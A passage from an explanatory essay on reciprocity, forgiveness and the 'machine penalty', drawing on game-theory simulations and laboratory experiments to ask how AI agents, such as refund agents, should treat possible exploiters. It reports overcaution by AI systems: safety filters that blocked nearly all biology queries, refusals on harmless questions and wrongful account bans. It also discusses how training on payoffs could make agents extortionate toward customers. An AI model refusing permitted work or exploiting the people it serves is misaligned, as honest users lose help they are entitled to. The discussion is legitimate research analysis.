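Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, repeated the simulations with more strategies. Generosity in one-off meetings became less common when defectors could switch to cooperating after the first round. It almost vanished under most conditions when the population also included tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A player facing tit-for-two-tats can defect in the first round to avoid the payoff loss from helping, then cooperate and lose nothing later.

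Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, replied that their theory predicts generosity will not reliably evolve when defecting first is the best way to start even a long relationship, because mistaking that relationship for a one-off meeting then does the agent no harm. But Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, found that generosity also fails to evolve reliably when agents can adjust as they learn how long a relationship will last.

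In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) model players who choose how much to give. Once the possible strategies included answering small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones, repeated dealings alone no longer sustained cooperation, even over 1,000 interactions. Repetition combined with competition between groups did sustain it.

One argument for trusting strangers is that wrongly refusing an honest user does more damage than wrongly trusting an exploiter. For an AI agent, this argument is strongest when a first refusal ends the relationship. A shop that can apologise and win a customer back loses less by being strict at first, so a good appeals process weakens the argument.

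### Graded responses

Besides paying or refusing a flagged claim, an agent can ask for evidence, such as a short video of the broken cup, or limit the loss by paying half. Suppose each request for evidence costs the shop $1, and 90% of honest customers but only 20% of exploiters satisfy it. Suppose also that 15% of honest customers who are paid half leave, and none retaliate. The table shows what each response costs the shop per 10,000 claims, compared with judging every flagged claim correctly.

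| Response to a flagged claim | 1% of claims false | 5% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | $720 | $3,600 | $14,400 |
| Pay half | $1,350 | $2,750 | $8,000 |
| Ask for evidence | $1,165 | $2,063 | $5,432 |
| Refuse | $4,356 | $4,180 | $3,520 |

With these figures, asking for evidence is the cheapest response when between about 2% and 13% of claims are false, a range that includes the 9% estimate for US returns. Paying without asking for evidence is cheapest below that range, and refusing is cheapest above it.

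Wrongly closing an account costs the shop much more than wrongly refusing a claim. Closing an honest customer's account loses all $40 of future profit and saves only the $8 claim. With exploiters at 5%, closing every flagged account would be better for the shop than refusing the claims only if each excluded exploiter would otherwise have got away with about three more false claims.

As a compromise, the shop can pay the first flagged claim and close the account only after a second flag. If the detector's mistakes are independent, an honest customer who makes ten claims has a 40% chance of at least one flag but only a 9% chance of two or more. Waiting for the second flag costs the shop about $9 more per exploiter than closing the account at the first. Like tit-for-two-tats, this policy never punishes someone who cheats once and then behaves, or who keeps opening new accounts.

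AI developers already use graded responses. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's coding tool passes requests that look like suspicious cyber activity to a less capable model and tells the user. After repeated flags, it may do this with all the user's requests until the user gets verified or the restriction lifts. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme that reduces blocking for security professionals who qualify. Both let honest users provide evidence, though a hobbyist may have none.

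### How often AI systems restrict legitimate users

Much of the data on wrongful restriction comes from safeguards against dangerous uses, not from refund desks. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Jordan gave six models 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from collections of requests that look unsafe. Jordan describes the classic collections as close to saturated, which suggests that current models refuse few of their prompts. People seldom make such requests in ordinary use, so these tests are better evidence about doubtful cases than about typical conversations.

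The rate can depend heavily on the user's occupation, as it did with Fable 5. When the model's safety filters flag a request, a less capable model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, while another, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

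The filters later became more lenient in some areas. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says that an update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often, and the Fable 5.1 system card says that Anthropic still blocks some harmless uses as a safety margin. The company began strict because it expected misuse, then relaxed some limits as its filters improved, which doesn't fit a steady loss of generosity.

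Account bans are a harsher restriction. The table combines half-yearly figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For late 2025, the number of bans comes from Anthropic, and the appeal figures come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for locked-out users that cites the company's data.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
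|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, overturned bans amounted to about 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher, because many people never appeal. If all bans had been mistaken at the rate that appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million would have been mistaken. That figure is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. Calculating the chance that an honest user gets banned would also require the number of honest accounts.

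### When forgiveness stops paying

Forgiveness is a poor policy when a single mistake can do great harm. Suppose an agent that resets passwords would cost an account's owner $5,000 by helping an impostor, while refusing the real owner would cost $10 in inconvenience. The agent should refuse anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of being an impostor. If 5% of requests come from impostors, a request cleared by the detector above still has a 0.55% chance of coming from one, so the agent should ask everyone for more evidence.

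Anthropic used similar reasoning when it launched Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology queries. It expected many false positives but judged that a single misuse could be catastrophic. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model made the false positives less harmful, because honest users still got an answer.

Accurate detection also weakens the case for forgiveness. If 5% of customers were exploiters and the shop's detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest customers, refusing every flagged claim would cost $84 per 10,000 claims, while paying them would cost $3,600.

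Refusing also becomes the better policy when exploiters are common, as in the last column of the table of responses. But if the exploiters' share of users later falls from 20% to 1%, the honest share of flagged users rises from 18% to 85%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A shop that refuses every flagged customer won't notice this, but it could find out by asking a random sample of them for evidence instead.

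## Laboratory experiments on forgiveness and reputation among people

The models describe which strategies succeed when players copy successful players or calculate their best reply. People also bring habits, suspicions and ideas about fairness to these games. In a laboratory, researchers can pay participants according to the payoff table, set the error rate and observe how they treat a partner who has failed to cooperate.

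### When cooperation gets started

Experimenters usually create a "shadow of the future", the prospect of further rounds, by giving each repeated game a fixed chance of ending after every round. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared such games with games of fixed length. The prospect of further rounds reduced opportunism, and the size of the effect closely matched theoretical predictions.

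In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette had people play many repeated games in a row. Cooperation declined to a low level with experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium. A 2007 draft of the paper points out that it did not always grow in games where it could. Their 2018 review, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pools data from many such experiments and confirms that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium supports it.

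A stricter test predicts cooperation better. It asks whether tit-for-tat is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or always defect. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, report that this test works well in experiments without errors. In the donation game it requires

δ ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, two people can keep cooperating in equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3, but starting to cooperate is a bad gamble for each of them unless δ is at least 1/2. A user who already knows that an agent reciprocates doesn't face this gamble and has reason to cooperate once δ reaches 1/3. A company may therefore gain by publishing its agent's policy, provided the policy isn't too lenient.

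### What people do when moves go wrong

Fudenberg and colleagues then added mistakes. They recruited 384 people at a Harvard laboratory and gave each pair a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, so relationships lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In the main sessions, every intended move had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite. Players knew this rate and learned when their own move had changed, but they saw only the partner's final move and not the one the partner had intended.

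Errors at this rate weaken a partner's response to good or bad conduct by a quarter, so GTFT's maximum forgiveness becomes q = 1 − c/(0.75δb). The table compares this maximum with what people did in their last four relationships.

| Benefit divided by cost | Highest forgiveness rate for GTFT | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
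|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 32% | under 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 24% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 39% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 62% | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Cooperation rose most between the ratios of 1.5 and 2, where it becomes an equilibrium. The stricter test predicted a large rise between 2 and 2.5, so it seems to predict cooperation less well when players make mistakes.

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, people overlooked 63% of first defections, far more than a generous tit-for-tat player could safely forgive. They protected themselves by counting consecutive bad rounds. In the sessions with higher ratios, the most common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three in a row. Some players then returned to cooperation, while others never did. At a ratio of 2, an estimated 28% of players cooperated until three consecutive rounds had included a defection by either side, and then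 defected for good.

Many players explained afterwards that they had given a partner the benefit of the doubt because the first defection was probably an error. In the experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues at a ratio of 4, people overlooked 42% of first defections when there were no errors, 77% when one move in 16 was an error, and 66% when one in eight was. Overall cooperation was 82% with errors in one move in 16, about the same as without errors, but fell to 59% with errors in one in eight.

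These players knew exactly how often moves went wrong. When an AI agent wrongly refuses a customer's honest claim, the customer lacks that information and may take the first refusal as deliberate. Telling customers that the system makes mistakes, and how to report one, would bring their situation closer to that of the players.

Strategies can't be observed directly, so Fudenberg and colleagues fitted 20 candidate strategies to people's choices. A player who followed some other rule would have counted toward the nearest candidate. They also tested whether people forgave at random, as GTFT does, and concluded that most did not. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. In 1996 Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski had interpreted their own experiment as evidence for that strategy, but Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the results fit permanent retaliation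 better, because people rarely cooperated after mutual defection.

### What leniency earned

From the estimated mix of strategies, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated what each strategy would earn in a relationship.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
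| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

In the simulation, lenient strategies did well when helping cost little relative to its benefit, but did badly when it cost more. People's earnings fit this pattern. Those who seemed to be playing always defect earned about 0.9 points less per round than everyone else when the benefit-to-cost ratio was 4, and about 0.1 points more when it was 1.5.

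Even so, about a quarter of players seemed to use the always-defect strategy at a ratio of 4. Some had almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. An AI developer could make the same mistake by launching a guarded agent without ever testing a more generous one.

The last row of the table describes an exploiter who defects once against a lenient partner, goes unpunished, and then cooperates. At every ratio from 2 up, this strategy would have earned more than any that people used, though only by 0.2% at a ratio of 4. Almost nobody in those sessions played that way. Participants had to discover the strategy themselves in about eleven relationships, whereas users of an AI agent can read about it online, so a lenient agent would probably be exploited more than lenient players were in the experiment.

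The stakes were also small. Thirty points were worth a dollar, so at a ratio of 4 the difference between tit-for-two-tats and always defect was about 29 cents per relationship. People may be less patient when a partner's defection costs them a $20 refund. The main finding seems reliable, since FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded.

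### Partners who give a little more

A strategy can also be generous by returning slightly more than it receives. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) tested this with participants in Amsterdam. In each of 53 rounds, they could give their partner up to ten coins, each worth half a guilder to its owner and a guilder to the other player. The partner was secretly a program. One version returned exactly what the participant had last given, and the other added one coin. In some groups, an error removed two coins from someone's gift in about 15% of rounds.

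| | Coins given to the strict partner | Coins given to the generous partner |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Errors in both players' gifts | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Errors in the participant's gifts | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Errors in the partner's gifts | 4.6 | 6.3 |

Errors greatly reduced how much people gave to the strict partner but hardly changed how much they gave to the generous one. Errors also lowered people's opinion of the strict partner, even though it followed the same rule with or without them.

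But averaged over all conditions, the generous partner earned 7.97 guilders per round and the strict partner 7.86, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all of the extra value went to the participants. Judging from the coins in the table, the generous partner earned roughly 0.35 guilders more per round than the strict one when there were errors, and about 0.6 less when there were none. This kind of generosity would therefore be worth adopting only if a company expected misunderstandings or valued its customers' gains for their own sake.

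An earlier experiment by the same group, in which errors sometimes added coins, gave weaker support. Errors again hurt the generous partner less than the strict one, but the generous partner did not receive more.

*Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) used a task more like providing a service. Participants and a programmed partner took turns delivering parcels for each other through a virtual city. Each second on the road earned the deliverer €0.60 and cost the sender €1.40, in play money that bought raffle tickets. Roadblocks sometimes delayed the partner by seven seconds, and participants could not tell whether a roadblock or dawdling had caused the delay.

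In the second of two experiments, with 122 people, a tit-for-tat partner matched the participant's last delivery time, and a generous partner delivered four seconds faster than that. Roadblocks lowered trust in the tit-for-tat partner from 4.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale, while trust in the generous partner stayed at about 4.2. With roadblocks, people delivered faster over time for the generous partner, but not for the tit-for-tat one. But averaged over all nine rounds, people treated the two partners similarly.

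Judging by the averages, the four-second gift was so large that the generous partner lost more from it than it gained from the slightly faster deliveries it got in return, so it probably earned less than the tit-for-tat partner. A longer game might not have changed this, since cooperation with the generous partner rose early and showed no clear increase in the last third. For an AI agent, small, regular concessions, such as free return postage, look safer than large ones.

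### Does extortion pay against people?

The two experiments mentioned earlier both paired people with extortionate programs. Generosity earned more than extortion in the 2014 experiment, but extortion sometimes earned more in the 2016 one. Their designs help explain the difference.

In Hilbe and colleagues' 2014 experiment, 60 German students played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program. The generous programs forgave 8% to 36% of defections, depending on the version and on the program's own last move. The students were not told who or what they were playing against. The generous programs earned about 24 cents per round and the extortionate ones about 20. Students cooperated with the generous programs in 68% of rounds and with the extortionate ones in 34%.

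People earned less when they cooperated less with extortionate programs. Against the harsher of the two programs, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a person about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half the participants said they cared about equality. But resisting cost them little money in this experiment, and people might give in to a company that controlled something they needed.

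The 2016 experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, used the harsher extortionate program and the more generous of the two generous programs, with the same relative payoffs. It varied the length of the game and whether the 256 students knew their partner was a program.

| | Told that the partner was a program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | no clear difference | generosity earned more |
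| **500 rounds** | extortion earned more | generosity earned more |

The group that played 60 rounds without being told that they faced a program repeated the German result, so the difference between the experiments doesn't seem to come from the country or the payoffs. Extra time was not enough by itself, since people who had not been told cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds. Only those who knew that they faced a program and had time to learn how it responded gave in.

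In that group, people cooperated about equally often with both programs, in 68% of rounds with the extortioner and 65% with the generous one. The extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26, while steady mutual cooperation would have earned 3. The generous program scored lower because it loses three points for every point its partner falls short of the mutual cooperation score. People still defected against it in about a third of rounds, and a less forgiving program might have lost less.

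Few customers deal with one shop 500 times, though they may deal that often with an assistant they use every day. They can also leave, which participants in these experiments could not do.

People turn to extortion when it brings a separate reward. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner.

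| | Cooperation | Average earnings per round, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 55% | 23 cents |
| Bonus open to one player | 35% | 19 cents |
| Bonus open to both players | 35% | 19 cents |

Without a bonus, nine players met the researchers' criteria for a generous strategy, and none of the others appeared extortionate. With a bonus, some players behaved like extortioners and kept doing so when their partners retaliated. They earned less from the game than the generous players had, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. This comparison includes only 9 generous and 19 extortionate players, selected by their results. Still, the experiment suggests that a principal could make an agent extortionate by scoring it on how much better it does than its customers.

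D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, also found people trying to extort each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, and in other games the attempt destroyed cooperation. People may also prefer extortioners as delegates. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), group members voted for representatives who got other groups to contribute more than their own group did. Companies choosing an AI agent might have the same preference.

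### Giving to people with a good name

All these experiments paired people who would meet again. In *Cooperation through Image Scoring in Humans* (2000), Wedekind and Milinski let Swiss students give money to other members of their group, and each recipient gained more than the giver paid. The students knew that the recipient would never have a chance to repay them, but they could see what that person had done for others. They gave more often to people who had been generous.

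This doesn't reveal why they gave, since some may have wanted to reward kindness and others to look good to future givers. Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated these motives in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), where only half of the players at any time had a record that others could see. Players whose own record was hidden still favoured recipients with good records, so some of the rewarding wasn't done to build a reputation. But people helped considerably more when their own record was visible.

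Players who helped mainly when others could see it earned more than those who helped regardless of who could see. Players who ignored other people's records also did better than those who rewarded good ones. Image scoring has this weakness in the models, where a player does best by helping even a known exploiter. People who are willing to earn a little less by being selective about whom they help can sustain a reputation system for the length of an experiment, but selection or training on payoffs might remove that willingness from AI agents.

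People also find it hard to judge a refusal by its reasons. In a 2001 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, one member of each group had secret instructions never to give. The researchers concluded that the others behaved more like image scorers than like people who excuse a justified refusal. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels made the reasons easier to see in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (2005). Givers gave more when they saw a recipient's last decision, and more still when they also saw how the person affected by that decision had behaved. A shared record of refund disputes might work better if each entry about a customer also included what the shop had done.

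## Laboratory experiments in which people face machines

Most participants in those experiments believed their partner was a person. Some of their leniency may have depended on this belief, because people may think a machine can't be hurt or disappointed. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate when they know their partner is a machine. It bears on the drift argument's first premise, that people exploit generous machines.

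### Trusting a machine and then exploiting it

The usual starting point is the nine experiments that Karpus and colleagues published in 2021. The researchers recruited 1,975 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person played one game once and could earn a bonus of up to $2. The researchers truthfully told players in the instructions whether their partner was another participant or an AI agent. The AI agent cooperated as often as people did.

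In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then cooperate, which gives each player 70 points, or defect, which gives the second player 100 and the first player nothing.

Most of the other participants played one of three games in which both players choose at the same time. The prisoner's dilemma was a donation game with b = 70 and c = 30, and each player received an extra 30 points regardless of the outcome. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects defection does better to cooperate. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator lowers the defector's payoff.

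| Decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People cooperated less with the AI than with humans when they could gain by defecting. Mistrust doesn't explain this gap, because they expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from humans. When cooperating served their own interests, as in the stag hunt, they cooperated about as readily with the AI as with humans. The stag hunt result also counts against the idea that people mainly want to beat machines, because a defector in that game can finish ahead of a cooperative partner by accepting a lower payoff than mutual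 cooperation would bring, and few people did.

In the ninth experiment, the partner's kindness was unmistakable. Midway through the game, the partner could not gain by continuing and risked ending up with nothing. If the partner continued anyway, the participant could either share the final reward equally or keep all of it. Of those who reached this point, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI. People who kept everything reported feeling less guilty if the partner was an AI.

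The evidence from the Trust game is the strongest, because the gap was very large and people exploited the AI again when another 422 played. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would each narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold in a test that allowed for a difference in either direction. When the researchers repeated the chicken experiment, people cooperated more with the AI than in the original. The researchers attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

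The Trust game also shows how training could make an agent less generous. An AI that trusted these second players would have earned an average of 24 points (34% of 70), compared with 30 for stopping at once. A human who trusted them would have averaged 53. Trusting earns more than stopping only if at least 43% of second players cooperate, so an agent trained on its own earnings would learn to stop at once. Every second player who would have cooperated would then get 30 points instead of 70.

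### Guilt in Japan and the United States

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues ran the same two games with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compares the results with the earlier American data.

| Decision | United States, human partner | United States, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
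|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated as second player in the Trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

An AI that trusted Japanese second players would have earned 39 points on average, more than the 30 it would have earned by stopping at once. The same training could therefore keep an agent generous in one country but make it guarded in another.

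The data are too weak to establish the paper's claim that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. Across both games, 69% of Japanese participants cooperated with a human when they knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, and 61% did so with an AI. The experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The evidence that the countries differ is stronger in the Trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the data are too uncertain to show a difference.

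People who had exploited a cooperative partner also rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human.

Guilt could explain why people in Japan held back from exploiting machines, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers asked about feelings only after the game, and the ratings given by exploiters leave out anyone who cooperated to avoid feeling guilty. Karpus and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. Japanese participants may care more about their reputation even when dealing with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from its earnings.

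### When a person bears the machine's losses

The AI in the first American experiments and the Japanese ones earned nothing for anyone, so exploiting it harmed no one. If people avoid exploiting others only when a person would lose money, they might treat an AI agent better when it acts on someone's behalf.

In their repeat experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. People still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but an institution may seem too distant to arouse much sympathy.

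In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) tested how people treat an artificial agent that acts for a person. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human, but in repeated games with a fixed number of rounds they were less likely to. The researchers also asked people what they expected their partner to do. Those who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an agent than a human.

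A principal therefore can't count on being treated as well through an agent as in person. People may also avoid thinking about the principal. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* (2024), an online experiment with 1,198 people, found that cooperation with a machine depends on what happens to the machine's earnings and what people know about where they go. It concludes that people form self-serving beliefs about who gets the money. A customer who wants an undeserved refund may similarly convince themselves that it costs nobody anything.

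The owner of a small shop could weaken that belief by having the agent say that refunds come out of the owner's income. In experiments that Karpus and colleagues cite, people shared more with a computer when they knew that its payoff went to another person. But people exploited the agent in *Exploiting the machine* even though it acted for someone, so the message would probably help only partly.

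Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when an AI made decisions for their partner, but behaved normally when they weren't sure whether it did. A company might also be tempted, then, to leave its customers unsure, but Karpus and colleagues warn that this could backfire, because people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a machine may start to exploit other people too.

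### What a single conversation changed

The agents that people exploited in those experiments often could not retaliate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested a partner that could talk and respond to defection. At two British universities, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and the rest with each other. The researchers told participants in the instructions which kind of partner they had.

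Each person played seven games, and the AI kept no memory from one game to the next. The continuation probability δ was 0.80, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points per round and mutual defection 17. A lone defector earned 37, and a lone cooperator earned nothing.

The table shows how often people cooperated and the estimated share who used each strategy. "Permanent retaliation" means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for the rest of the game.

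| Partner and chat | Cooperation | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Permanent retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

One conversation at the start of each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human, but the difference was borderline significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The safest conclusion is that people cooperated no less with the AI than with a human once they could talk.

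The low cooperation rate without chat isn't evidence of a machine penalty either, because nobody in the experiment played a human without chat. Anwar and Georgalos compare it with an earlier experiment that used the same payoffs, in which people without chat cooperated with each other in only 26% of rounds. But one signal in ten was wrong in that experiment, which makes cooperation harder. A smaller problem is that the two groups that chatted with the AI were at one university and the other two were at another, so both main comparisons also compare different student populations.

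The AI used the chat to tell people what it would do. Before the first round, 98% of the AI's contributions included a commitment to cooperate and 96% a threat to punish defection. About half stated tit-for-tat outright. Only 21% of people's contributions contained any such rule. This supports the suggestion in the last section that a company may gain by publishing its agent's policy. However, the AI combined promises, threats and explanations in a live conversation, so it isn't clear that a written notice would work as well.

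People seem to have been more forgiving toward the AI than toward a human when they could talk before every round. The estimated share who always cooperated rose from 15% with a human to 40% with the AI, while the share who played tit-for-tat fell from 40% to zero. The fall in tit-for-tat is clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation could be chance. The two strategies differ only after someone defects, and only 16% of the rounds in that condition followed a defection, so there was little data to tell them apart.

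If customers do become this trusting, a company will find it easier to exploit them.

### How the AI responded to defection

GPT-5.2 started generously and then reciprocated. In every condition, it cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games, and its most common estimated strategy was tit-for-tat, which accounted for 90% of its play without chat. Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without chat, and the person defected first in nearly all of those.

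This made exploiting tit-for-tat a poor plan. Someone who always defected against it could expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of about four more, for a total of 105, while someone who always cooperated could expect 150. At 8 pence a point, always defecting would earn £3.60 less in the one game that counted for payment.

People without chat may have gradually learned this. Both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and in 52% in the last three. An AI agent that reciprocates may therefore be exploited often when it is new, and less as people learn how it responds. A company that judged the agent by its first month could give up on generosity too soon.

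Without chat, the AI almost always punished a defection. Its punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average and often continued until the game ended. People punished for between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds on average and often didn't punish at all. Some of this difference may be due to how the AI's partners played, because tit-for-tat keeps punishing a partner who keeps defecting. Still, a customer's accidental defection could lead to a long dispute if an agent waited for the customer to cooperate first.

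The AI was more lenient when it could talk before every round. In 108 cases, a player threatened punishment after the partner had defected in the previous round, but the player then defected in only half of these cases. Anwar and Georgalos describe such threats as largely bluff. Nearly all of them probably came from the AI, which made roughly 40 times as many threats as people did. Some may have been warnings about what would happen next time.

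In this game, a player could forgive half of all defections and still be just about safe from constant defection. If GTFT forgives defections at a rate q, a player who always defects against it can expect 105 + 80q points, which exceeds the 150 from steady cooperation only if q is above 56%.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested how generous a machine should be when people never meet the same partner twice. In their experiment, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Both players sent two messages each before choosing. The partner was either another student or an agent with one of three personas, based on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model.

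| Persona | Aim in its instructions | What the agent did | People's cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | help the other player | always or almost always cooperated | about half a standard deviation lower |
| Fair | balance both players' interests, slightly favouring its own | mostly cooperated, but sometimes broke a promise | no significant difference |
| Selfish | serve its own interest | mostly defected | about one standard deviation lower |

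Only the fair agent overcame the machine penalty. In conversation, all three agents often got people to agree to cooperate, but people then broke more of those agreements with the cooperative and selfish agents than with the fair one.

People rated both the cooperative agent and the fair agent as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, so dislike or distrust doesn't explain why the cooperative agent failed. But when the researchers paid people to guess how much others had cooperated, those who had faced the cooperative agent were divided between expecting others to cooperate in return and expecting them to exploit it. People who had faced the fair agent expected the most cooperation from others. What people expected of others was the best predictor of how much they cooperated themselves.

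Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop if the other side doesn't cooperate. Most of the fair agents' broken promises fit this idea. Reviewers who read the agents' reasoning attributed the broken promises mainly to an aversion to risk or inequality.

Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. This doesn't show that breaking promises helps. The agents considered past results before choosing, so some may have broken promises because people had defected. The personas also affected what the agents wrote. An agent can withhold cooperation without breaking its word by promising to cooperate only as long as the other side does, as GPT-5.2 did.

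The experiment also does not establish whether people penalised the cooperative agent for being a machine or for being unconditionally kind. No human partner had instructions to always cooperate, and people might have exploited such a person just as much. In a second version, participants knew only that their partner might be a human or a machine, and the main results were the same. This suggests the agents' conduct mattered more than whether participants were told they were machines.

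Making a machine look human seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues note that human-like faces and emotional expressions had little effect in earlier research. The gender given to a machine may be an exception, according to *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025).

### Why the experiments disagree

Repetition, communication, the agent's behavior and the participants' country could each help explain why the machine penalty appears in some experiments but not others. Researchers have tested part of each explanation within a single experiment. The rest relies on comparisons between experiments that differ in several ways at once.

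| Explanation | Tested within one experiment | Inferred from different experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | the penalty appeared in games with a fixed number of rounds, but not in one-shot games | open-ended relationships remove the penalty |
| Communication | people cooperated more with an AI after talking to it | talking narrows the gap between machines and humans |
| Agent's conduct | people cooperated more with a fair agent than with a selfish or an unconditionally cooperative one | people treat a kind machine worse than an equally kind person because it never retaliates |
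| Country | Americans exploited an AI more than Japanese people did in the Trust game | country explains the results with Chinese and British students |

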